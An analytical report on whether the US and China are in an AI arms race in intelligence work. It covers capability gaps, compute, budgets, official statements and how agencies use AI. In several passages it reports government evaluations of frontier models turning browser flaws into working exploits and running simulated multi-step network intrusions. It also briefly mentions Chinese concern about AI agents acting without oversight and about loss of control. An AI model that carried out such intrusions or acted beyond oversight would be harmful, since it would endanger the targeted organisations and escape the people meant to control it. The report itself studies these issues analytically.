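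Pruet and colleagues drew on conversations with 18 people, all at American institutions. They include former defence and White House officials (such as Neuberger), leaders of nuclear weapons laboratories, and OpenAI's own chief economist. The interviews record what people who have run US security policy believe, but they can't establish whether those beliefs are right, and they include no Chinese view. The interviewees also disagreed. Pat Fitch, deputy director at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the most important thing was "to get there first". Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, thought the effect on the armed forces would depend mostly on how well they absorbed the technology, and many others also considered adoption decisive.

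OpenAI sells AI and needs enormous data centres, so it gains if governments come to see computing power as national power. The paper even proposes that governments track "National Inference Compute", the rate at which a country's computers can produce AI output of a given quality. But Pruet and colleagues also concede that, as of February 2026, AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because the models were not good enough or because nobody knew how to use so much of their output.

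### Early and late industrialisers

The best-known historical evidence concerns the industrial revolution. Scharre reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that between 1830 and 1890 income per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by 7 per cent in Russia, which lagged. This gap came from a small difference in yearly growth. Income that doubles in 60 years grows by about 1.2 per cent a year, while Russia's grew by about 0.1 per cent.

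The same thing happened between continents. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactures and China about a third. By 1900 Europe produced 62 per cent, China 6 per cent and India less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land.

These figures are good evidence that failing to adopt a general-purpose technology can be ruinous, but poor evidence that a country has to be first. Germany began decades after Britain and at the start relied heavily on British machines, yet it is on the winning side of the comparison. Russia could have bought the same machines. It also kept serfdom until 1861 and had few engineers, so the effect of late industry cannot be separated in these figures from that of everything else that held the country back.

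The timescale is also a problem, because the advantage took two generations to build up and a lead of a few months in steam power would have made no visible difference to it. Income also did not translate directly into power. Russia was still a great power in 1914, with the largest army in Europe.

### Diffusion against invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters more than inventing it. In most theories of technology and power, a country rises by dominating a new industry while it is young. Ding points out that technologies such as electricity raise productivity only after many other industries have learned to use them, which takes decades.

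His main cases fit that account. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of their economy. They could do so because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It did not, Ding argues, because the United States put computers to use more widely.

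Lewis reaches a similar view in his CEPA essay. He expects the country best at creating and accommodating technological change to do better economically, and complains that discussions of AI skip the many steps between the technology and national power.

By Ding's standard, it is not obvious who leads in AI. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, though this comparison leaves out state funding. But China installed industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of capable Chinese ones. Robots are a rough proxy for the use of AI, and the number of developers doesn't show how many factories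 and hospitals use their models well.

Ding's evidence comes from only a handful of industrial revolutions, and he is explaining economic power. An intelligence service can buy or build a hacking system, train a few hundred people to use it and start work without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt AI. So his argument is strong against the claim that an AI lead decides national power in general, but weaker against the claim that it gives one country's spies an edge.

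### What a lead could win against a nuclear power

Even a large economic and military advantage gives a state only limited power over a rival with nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues this in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He doubts that even human-level AI would let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never rehearse such an operation in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep their controls off computer networks or find other ways of delivering them.

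Pruet and colleagues imagine a future in which this might fail. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, and missile submarines that the US Navy is now building to last for decades could be easy to find. Fearon would presumably answer that a threatened state would turn to other weapons in time. They therefore disagree about whether AI can speed up attack much more than the response to it.

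The early nuclear period supports Fearon's view. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during those years. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by using its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, which few people who talk of winning say they want.

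Other contributors to the RAND collection are more concerned with how the race affects its participants. Karl Mueller fears a needless attack on a rival that only seems close to a decisive advantage, and Miles Brundage fears that haste will make developers careless. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone has got, which a faster and more open race could shorten. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognisable as military.

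However, nuclear weapons do not protect secrets. A government that learns its rival's negotiating position or next missile design gains an advantage without using force.

### How many months the United States leads by

American companies have developed every frontier AI model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index of ability. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

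The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar figure by another route. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine sets of problems that it had chosen in advance. It treated the models as students sitting an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each problem j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the problem is

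p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a problem that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek itself chose, the gap looked more like two months.

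The average hides large differences between kinds of task:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished problems) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles (largely unpublished) | 79% | 46% |
| Repairing faults in software | 81% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |

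The gap is widest in hacking, the ability closest to intelligence work, and nearly disappears in mathematics tests that both models find easy.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models at one kind of programming, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. But the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind the best American ones, and probably about six.

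The gap in hacking ability was still large. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

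In October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, close to the 2.7 per cent that Stanford's researchers had found in the spring. Percentages like these are hard to interpret because many scoring scales have no true zero. On CAISI's scale, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 37 per cent below GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to both scores would cut the gap to 20 per cent without changing either model's odds of solving any problem.

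Two months later, Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model was among the top ten in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 18 points, up from 4 in January. Part of the increase came from a new version of the test, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks for AI agents. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

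American restrictions may explain some of that. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, a leading Chinese developer, was behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had gotten better at preventing distillation.

For released models, a lead of roughly four to eight months is a fair estimate for most of 2026, and the lead may now be growing. None of these comparisons covers either side's unreleased models.

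### The gap in computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's biggest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 2 would have the equivalent of well over a million.

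In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's chip production to provide about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Developers' spending shows a similar gap. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

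Lewis argued that neither side could deny AI to the other, because a country with weaker chips could use more of them. Chip supply now looks like more of a bottleneck than he allowed. AI chips need special fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. The ratio should fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine times, which offsets much of Huawei's gain in memory.

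Chinese companies have partly escaped the chip shortage by renting American chips abroad. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts this. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost that access entirely. China compensates mainly with electricity. Tian and Wen think its vast expansion of power supply could help narrow the gap with the US, though extra power is of limited use without chips (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026).

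An intelligence service needs only a small part of a country's computers. Horinger alone could run a very large number of AI agents, if the government gave them priority over other users. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would take to redirect computing power in an emergency, and a country with less computing power could do better on that measure. The two countries therefore come closer to meeting the first of the five tests, rough comparability, when judged by the computing power their spies can use than by what their companies own.

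### Why the follower stays close

Surprisingly, a country with so much less computing power is only months behind. Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that AI knowledge leaks to competitors. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, its first model to reason at length before answering, it kept its methods secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

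They admit that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. These leads depend on factories and practical skills that nobody can learn from a paper. An American lead in chips may be similarly durable even if the lead in models is not.

A follower that copies also depends on the leader more than its scores suggest. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities China develops with its own computers, people and data from those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and the use of American models. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If much of China's progress depends on American work, China would slow down too. That weakens the argument that the United States must go as fast as it can to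 stay ahead, because American progress also speeds up China's.

### Whether the lead compounds

The strongest reason to expect a small lead to become permanent is that AI can help build better AI. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its model, Claude, has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. Arbel and Tokson doubt that using AI to improve AI will produce runaway growth, because research usually brings diminishing returns and because chips and electricity will still be scarce.

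Runaway growth in AI would not by itself make a country's lead longer, but it would widen the gap in ability at any one moment. Suppose that each country's AI speeds up its AI research, and that the speed-up depends only on how good the AI is. A country seven months behind then gets every speed-up seven months later, so it stays seven months behind however explosive the growth. If ability, on some suitable measure, doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as capable, compared with about 11 times if ability doubles every two months.

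As of the summer of 2026, frontier models had improved almost twice as fast in the latest two years as in the two before, according to Epoch AI, yet the lag had not steadily lengthened. Mowshowitz remarks that the months are "denser" now. Seven months of progress at the recent pace would have taken about 13 months at the old pace.

The lag grows only if the leader gets through a given stage faster than the follower later does. More computing power could make that happen, since a country that can run more AI systems as researchers gets more research out of the same model. The widening gap in Artificial Analysis's ranking may be an early sign of this, or it may only reflect the new American restrictions and a burst of releases. A single autumn is too short a period to tell which.

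### What a few months are worth to a spy

A seven-month lead is trivial on the timescale of the industrial revolution, but in espionage it could be very valuable, because stolen information can outlast the advantage that made the theft possible. The United States keeps some information secret for 50 or 75 years. Pruet and colleagues cite a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that sets US encryption standards, that an enemy can copy encrypted messages today and store them until it has a computer able to read them. An intruder who gets into a network during a seven-month lead and stays hidden for three years can collect secrets for all three years.

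Neuberger's own example, the U-2, shows that a country can lose an advantage but keep what it gained from it. Flights over the Soviet Union began in 1956 and ended less than four years later, in May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down one of the planes. The United States kept the photographs it had already taken.

Secret methods stay exclusive for less time than stolen documents. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans, from technological secrets, which anyone clever enough can rediscover. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography, the basis of much of today's secure communication, in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but academics in the United States published the idea in 1976. An AI system that finds ways into networks is also a technological secret, and its owner may not have even the few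 years that GCHQ had. Arbel and Tokson think AI companies' data centres are easier to break into than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. A rival that copied the model would have the method at once.

If the victim's defenders get an equally good model seven months later, they can use it to search their networks for intruders who arrived in the meantime. The attacker's head start may then produce seven months of secrets or several years, depending on how thoroughly the defenders search and whether they had fixed the flaws before the intruder arrived.

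The American lead may hardly matter against poorly defended targets. Kimi K3 reached the end of the simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and the best of the earlier American models did so in six or seven. That network had no active defenders, and the testers had already given the model a foothold in it. A spy service that can attack careless organisations repeatedly may not need the best model. The American lead will probably matter most against well-defended systems, which require the kind of attack that the leading models achieved 20 times out of 41 and Kimi K3 never achieved.

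## Official records of what governments say, spend and reorganise

Two states can have closely matched AI without racing each other. The third of the five tests is whether each state's effort grows because of the other's. Speeches, reorganisations and budgets are all relevant evidence, but officials choose what to say about secret work and publish little about what it costs.

### Chen Yixin's article

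Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China judges the dangers of AI. Chen listed six dangers, which 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) gives in the original Chinese.

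He put political security first. He wrote that hostile forces could use faked video, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk.

Chen listed hacking second, in the passage that named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. He predicted a phase of "AI versus AI", in which both attack and defence would run automatically. He wrote that some countries and organisations could already find software flaws in large numbers and link them into complex attacks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

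The third risk was espionage. Chen accused foreign services of using AI to trawl the web, mine data and build profiles of people. He also blamed Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products, and warned that a popular open-source agent nicknamed "lobster" could let outsiders take control of a device.

The other three were foreign technology controls, disruption to Chinese society from biased or opaque algorithms, and the changing character of war. For the last, he cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, where he thought AI was moving from a supporting role to a key one.

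The passages on hacking, technology controls and war are about the United States, by name or by obvious implication, while the passage on algorithms is about China itself. The passage on political security is harder to attribute to either country. A Chinese dissident can also fake a video with a Chinese model, so Chen would have had that worry even if American AI had not advanced. The article is good evidence that American models alarm the MSS, but weaker evidence that they are its main reason for acting.

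AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that the hacking ability of the best models has changed how Beijing sees the dangers. It also reports that AI agents acting without oversight would rank very high among Beijing's concerns, though a government could have that fear even without a rival.

### What China did next

Chen called for a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A day after his article came out, the Cyberspace Administration released a new version of its AI governance framework. Martin reports that the new version concentrates on agents and robots, treats loss of control as a core risk, and is guidance rather than law. Officials must have nearly finished the framework before Chen's article appeared, so it cannot have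 been a response, though both may have come from the same planning.

In the following weeks, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for AI. It makes the provider of a generative AI program liable only if the provider was at fault, but sets a stricter standard for robots (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). Neither measure has much to do with American espionage.

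A report from October fits the idea of a countermove better. Antipov (2026) writes in *Великая китайская нейростена. Пекин прячет от мира свои лучшие наработки в кибербезе* that Beijing is keeping its best AI work on cyber security from the rest of the world. That would stop foreign services from seeing the tools China uses to attack or defend networks. It would also be hard to reconcile with Chen's article, which criticised other countries for building "closed-source ecosystems".

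### Chinese companies as CIA targets

Five days before Chen's article appeared, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, spoke at a cyber security conference in Washington. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, quotes him as saying that competition with China was "unlike anything the United States has ever faced before". He argued that this competition called for new intelligence targets because much of the relevant information was now in the private sector. He expected the outcome to depend on "who has the superior technology". AFCEA's *CIA Deputy Director*, an account of the same talk, reports that he also promised "more aggressive operations and more technical proficiency".

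*Η CIA αλλάζει στόχο* (Νιάκα, 2026) reports that Ellis regards Chinese companies as legitimate targets, particularly in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. It adds that American officials see a much blurrier line between state and business in China than at home. Neither MeriTalk nor AFCEA quotes the phrase "legitimate targets", which may be a paraphrase that became fixed as other outlets repeated it. There is little doubt about the substance, since a service that wants new targets in a rival country's private sector intends to spy on its companies.

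China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 11 September. *China slams US espionage against Chinese enterprises* (闫, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who condemned the "bandit logic of hegemony" and threatened to punish offenders under the Counter-Espionage Law. The full statement (商务部, 2026) also makes a legal argument, citing a 2014 presidential directive and a 2022 executive order that both forbid American agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage.

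The ministry left out part of those rules. They allow the United States to collect foreign commercial information to protect national security, and they govern signals intelligence (intercepted communications), not the CIA's human sources. The rules restrict the purpose of the spying, which Ellis has described in two ways. In September 2026 he spoke of giving the president and other policymakers an advantage in the economic competition, which the rules permit if national security is at stake. But in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), the agency's top priority included helping American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage", which is much closer to what the rules forbid.

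Ellis was probably not announcing a new activity either. A Honolulu Star-Advertiser article from Joe Biden's presidency describes the CIA as pouring resources into collecting intelligence on Chinese companies developing AI and quantum computers. The MSS was meanwhile stepping up its spying on American companies whose technology had both civilian and military uses. David Cohen, then the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency was reorganising to meet the challenge, and in 2021 it had already set up one new centre for China and another for technology. The main change in September 2026 was that a senior official talked about it. The New York Times called his comments "rare", according to Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026).

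### Moves and countermoves in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that her office, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, would shrink by more than 40 per cent and save over $700 million a year. The same month, China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which Cowhig describes as a national strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life.

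In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the next five-year plan that called for stronger national security capacity in ten fields, including AI, data and the deep sea. 光明日报's *加强新兴领域国家安全能力建设* (2026) places these fields at the forefront of great-power rivalry but says the policy is not a temporary measure. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on AI agents. According to 经济日报's *人工智能重塑网络安全治理格局* (2026), the policy calls for security rules covering agents from development to maintenance, and for a system for sharing warnings about suppliers.

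The pace picked up after Anthropic disclosed Mythos in April 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that security companies and leading state universities were building teams of AI agents and human specialists for both attack and defence. Mallett's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (2026) reports that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws by the end of June. However, Kimi K3 later failed to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, which suggests that this step was still difficult for Chinese models.

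In July, *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to the companies' models, and said this mirrored an American crackdown. *三问美国情报头子* (凤凰网, 2026), a commentary hostile to Ellis, lists three American accusations from the same summer, which are included in the table.

| Date | Move | Cites the rival? | Other causes |
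|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | CIA makes the technology race with China its top priority | Yes | Staff cuts and a new emphasis on drug cartels |
| Aug 2025 | US intelligence director cuts her office | No | Efficiency, domestic politics |
| Aug 2025 | China publishes AI Plus | No | Economic growth, public services |
| Oct 2025 | Chinese party leaders call for stronger security in ten fields | Not by name | Five-year planning cycle |
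| May 2026 | China issues policy on AI agents | No | Product safety, supply chains |
| June 2026 | FBI seizes 13 internet domains that it says Chinese intelligence used for recruiting | Yes | None stated |
| June 2026 | Chinese companies and universities organise against AI-driven attacks | Yes (Mythos) | Demand for security products |
| July 2026 | China considers a law against AI theft | Reportedly mirrors US restrictions | Protecting companies' technology |
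| Aug 2026 | US Justice Department accuses hackers it links to the Chinese state | Yes | None stated |
| Sept 2026 | US agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of taking trade secrets on a large scale | Yes | American companies' commercial interests |
| 8 Sept 2026 | Ellis speaks of new targets in the private sector | Yes | Threats from Russia, Iran and terrorists |
| 11 Sept 2026 | China threatens to use its Counter-Espionage Law | Yes | None stated |
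| 13 Sept 2026 | Chen's article | Yes (two US models) | Political control, social disruption |
| 14 Sept 2026 | China updates its AI governance framework | No | Loss of control over agents |
| Oct 2026 | China reportedly withholds its best cyber security AI | Unclear | Unclear |

The rival country is mentioned much more often in the second half of the table than in the first, partly because journalists cover accusations more eagerly than supply-chain guidance. Chinese documents also tend to use "some countries" where an American official would name China, so the absence of a rival's name is weak evidence that a document is not about that rival.

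Few of the entries form a clear move and countermove. Ellis's speech and the ministry's reply do, but a threat to enforce an existing law takes no resources. Mythos is a better example because it prompted visible work in China within about two months. But Anthropic is a private company and had commercial reasons to build a better model whatever the MSS was doing. The CIA's concern, as Ellis states it, is also mainly about companies, specifically what Chinese firms know and make.

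So each government appears to be reacting to the other's industry at least as much as to its spies. In Richardson's model, commerce raises both sides' efforts through the terms g and h, and each side then reacts to the other's increase. This would only partly satisfy the third test. American AI companies would probably have grown without a Chinese rival, but the MSS would have had less reason to worry about hacking if Mythos had been Chinese.

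Some of this effort targets countries other than the main rival. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Such work would add to China's capabilities even if the United States had no intelligence services.

### The intelligence budget

The United States publishes two intelligence budget totals each year, one for the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA and most work that serves the government as a whole, and one for the Military Intelligence Program, which funds intelligence that supports the armed forces.

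| Fiscal year | National ($bn) | Military ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 65.7 | 24.1 | 89.8 |
| 2023 | 71.7 | 27.9 | 99.6 |
| 2024 | 76.5 | 29.8 | 106.3 |
| 2025 (requested) | 73.4 | 28.2 | 101.6 |
| 2026 (requested) | 81.9 | 33.6 | 115.5 |

If inflation was 5 per cent in fiscal 2023 and 3 per cent a year afterwards, which is close to the official figures, the total grew by about 5.6 per cent in real terms in 2023 and 3.6 per cent in 2024. The 2026 request was 13.7 per cent above the 2025 request, or a little over 10 per cent after inflation. That increase alone would reach Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

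But the 2025 request was a low starting point, $4.7 billion below what Congress had provided for 2024. Wallace's smoothing keeps a single jump like this from counting as a race. From 2022 to the 2026 request, real growth averages 2.9 per cent a year, below the 4 to 5 per cent he considered normal.

Fiscal 2027 could be different. The intelligence total would have to reach about $131 billion to grow 10 per cent in real terms over the 2026 request. In January 2026 President Trump called for a fiscal 2027 defence budget of $1.5 trillion, about 50 per cent more than the year before. That increase would put growth in total American military spending far above Wallace's threshold, whatever share went to intelligence.

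China publishes no comparable totals. Its budget groups state security with the police and the courts under public security, and the MSS does not release its own accounts. Provincial governments pay for some of the ministry's local work. Spending on the PLA's intelligence units is not listed separately in the defence budget, which many foreign analysts think is incomplete.

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025. Consumer prices were flat, so real growth was about 7 per cent, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. If Chinese intelligence spending grew at the same rate, which is only a guess, multiplying the two countries' rates as Wallace did would give a score of about 20, compared with 100 for two states that each increase spending by 10 per cent.

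经济日报 cites a forecast that China's cyber security market will grow from $11 billion in 2023 to $17.1 billion in 2028, or 9.2 per cent a year. Companies and hospitals buy these products as well as ministries, so the growth may have more to do with crime than with US espionage.

### How much of the money goes on AI

Neither country publishes what its intelligence services spend on AI. Scharre put AI spending across American defence in 2021 at about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the budget, and later estimated roughly 1 per cent.

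Official figures for AI spending vary with what is counted. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025, about 0.2 per cent of its budget. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.3 per cent of a much larger budget, but most of that request was for drones and other vehicles, including their airframes and engines. Roughly 1 per cent is still a reasonable estimate of AI's share of defence spending, but it may be too low for intelligence, where more of the work is processing information.

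Such a small share could grow very fast without noticeably changing the totals. If AI took 1 per cent of the intelligence request for 2026, it would cost about $1.2 billion. Quadrupling that would take another $3.5 billion, or 3 per cent of the whole request, and an agency could cover much of the increase by employing fewer people. Ellis's plans are consistent with this. He wants a "minimal workforce" with more technical skill, and he says officers already have advanced models to work with. The CIA has just taken on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years, though.

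Governments also get a lot of AI that they did not pay to develop. American private investment in AI is about two and a half times the entire intelligence budget request. An intelligence service that buys access to a commercial model pays a small fraction of what the model cost to build, so the service's abilities may improve greatly while its budget hardly changes.

On the second test, the budgets do not show abnormally fast growth, but they could not rule it out either. On the third, the evidence counts against an arms race, because the more a service relies on commercial AI, the more its growing abilities come from companies competing for customers. Wallace would have treated that competition as a cause outside the rivalry.

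### Who gains from talk of a race

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that talk of a race has persuaded governments to give up safety rules in the hope of getting ahead. He thinks this defeats its own purpose because leads in AI are short and unregulated AI also endangers the country that builds it. In his view, the idea survives because it suits technology companies, which want to avoid accountability, and politicians, who like a simple story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues describe technology firms as power brokers in the competition between states. A company that sells AI models to a government and also advises it on the danger of a rival's models has a good deal of influence over both the supply of AI and the government's demand for it.

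Similar suspicions circulate in China. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) warns that the concentration of power in a few technology giants may intensify geopolitical competition. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research centre with links to the MSS. The Global Times commentary accuses the CIA of looking for new threats to prove that it is not obsolete. Chinese companies also have products to sell, and in 经济日报 an executive of the security company NSFOCUS calls for using "AI against AI" in much the same words as Chen. The article offers the company's automated hacking test as an example of the new defences.

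Anthropic gains from being thought to have a formidable model, but its claims may still be true. British and American government testers ran their own tests of hacking ability and found the best American models far ahead of Kimi K3. Chen had no reason to promote Anthropic, though a security minister does have reasons to publicise threats.

The case for deregulation requires both a real threat and safety rules that slow a country down enough to matter. China's record casts doubt on the second condition. Martin notes that public-facing AI services there must pass a government security review and register before they launch. Even so, China's best models were only months behind for most of 2026, and its shortage of chips is a more likely explanation for that gap than its rules.

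## Agency disclosures and procurement records on AI in analysis and human spying

Officials' speeches, articles in the CIA's professional journal and the Chinese military's requests to suppliers give some idea of how intelligence services use AI, which budgets don't show. Companies' descriptions of their products also help, though sellers have reason to exaggerate.

### What AI does at each stage

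Most of the AI that intelligence services have disclosed helps them to make sense of information they have already collected.

Suppose a service intercepts 50,000 phone calls in a day. Speech recognition turns them into text. A language model translates the text and picks out the few hundred calls about, say, a shipyard. Another program extracts who spoke, what happened, where and when, and links this to older records of the same people, so an analyst can see that one caller met a naval officer last month. A language model then drafts a paragraph for a report and checks it, for example by flagging a judgement with no evidence behind it. Photographs go through similar steps, with software marking ships or vehicles for a person to look at.

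An early mistake is hard to catch later. If the translation turns a denial into an admission, the draft may be clear and well argued but wrong, and only someone who checks the recording will find the error.

### The CIA's account of its own adoption

The fullest American disclosure is Michael Ellis's speech of 9 April 2026. According to Defense One, he said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico's account, describes the projects as tests in areas such as data processing and translation, so the figure does not mean the CIA has 300 AI systems in daily use.

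Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, but would not "do the thinking". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) puts their introduction within two years, while Defense One puts it in the "coming years". Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

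Semafor describes the CIA's AI-generated report as written without human involvement and The Decoder calls it fully autonomous, but Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate it. None of them says what the report was about, who read it or whether it was accurate, so it could have been anything from a digest of foreign newspapers to an assessment of a rival's war plans.

Ellis also said that the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, including how China uses AI. This is not evidence that the CIA itself uses AI, since analysts could have written all of these reports without it. The figure is useful for the second and third tests because it shows fast growth in an activity aimed partly at the main rival. But Ellis gave no starting number, and twice as many reports may not contain twice as much information.

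CIA director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," according to *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Scharre feared that states would cut corners in this way if they believed they were racing, though Ratcliffe's remark does not show that the CIA has skipped any particular test.

Suppliers can slow the CIA down too. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase the models out. Without naming Anthropic, Ellis said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI, and that it was looking to buy from several.

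Some people who have worked on the CIA's technology think the biggest changes are still to come. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) acknowledge in *Emergent Intelligence* that their ideas for the agency depend on substantial advances in AI. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior analyst, warns that US intelligence could become obsolete before it notices.

Otto (2026) reports in *CIA's Michael Ellis says cyber intelligence is changing how the agency operates* that in September 2026 Ellis credited cyber intelligence with enabling American special forces to find and seize the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. His claim is unusual because it ties a kind of intelligence to a result that anyone can check. However, cyber intelligence need not involve AI, and success against Venezuela is weak evidence of an advantage over China.

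Other governments have disclosed less. Semafor mentions that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was already using AI in 2024, but does not describe how. Russia has disclosed too little to support a comparison.

### Chinese military papers, patents and sales claims

China's services do not give speeches like Ellis's, so outsiders have to infer what they do from other evidence. Haver (2025) read military newspapers, research papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' publicity for *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future, an American company that sells threat intelligence. She concluded that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work, and that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" adapted both Chinese and foreign language models for it.

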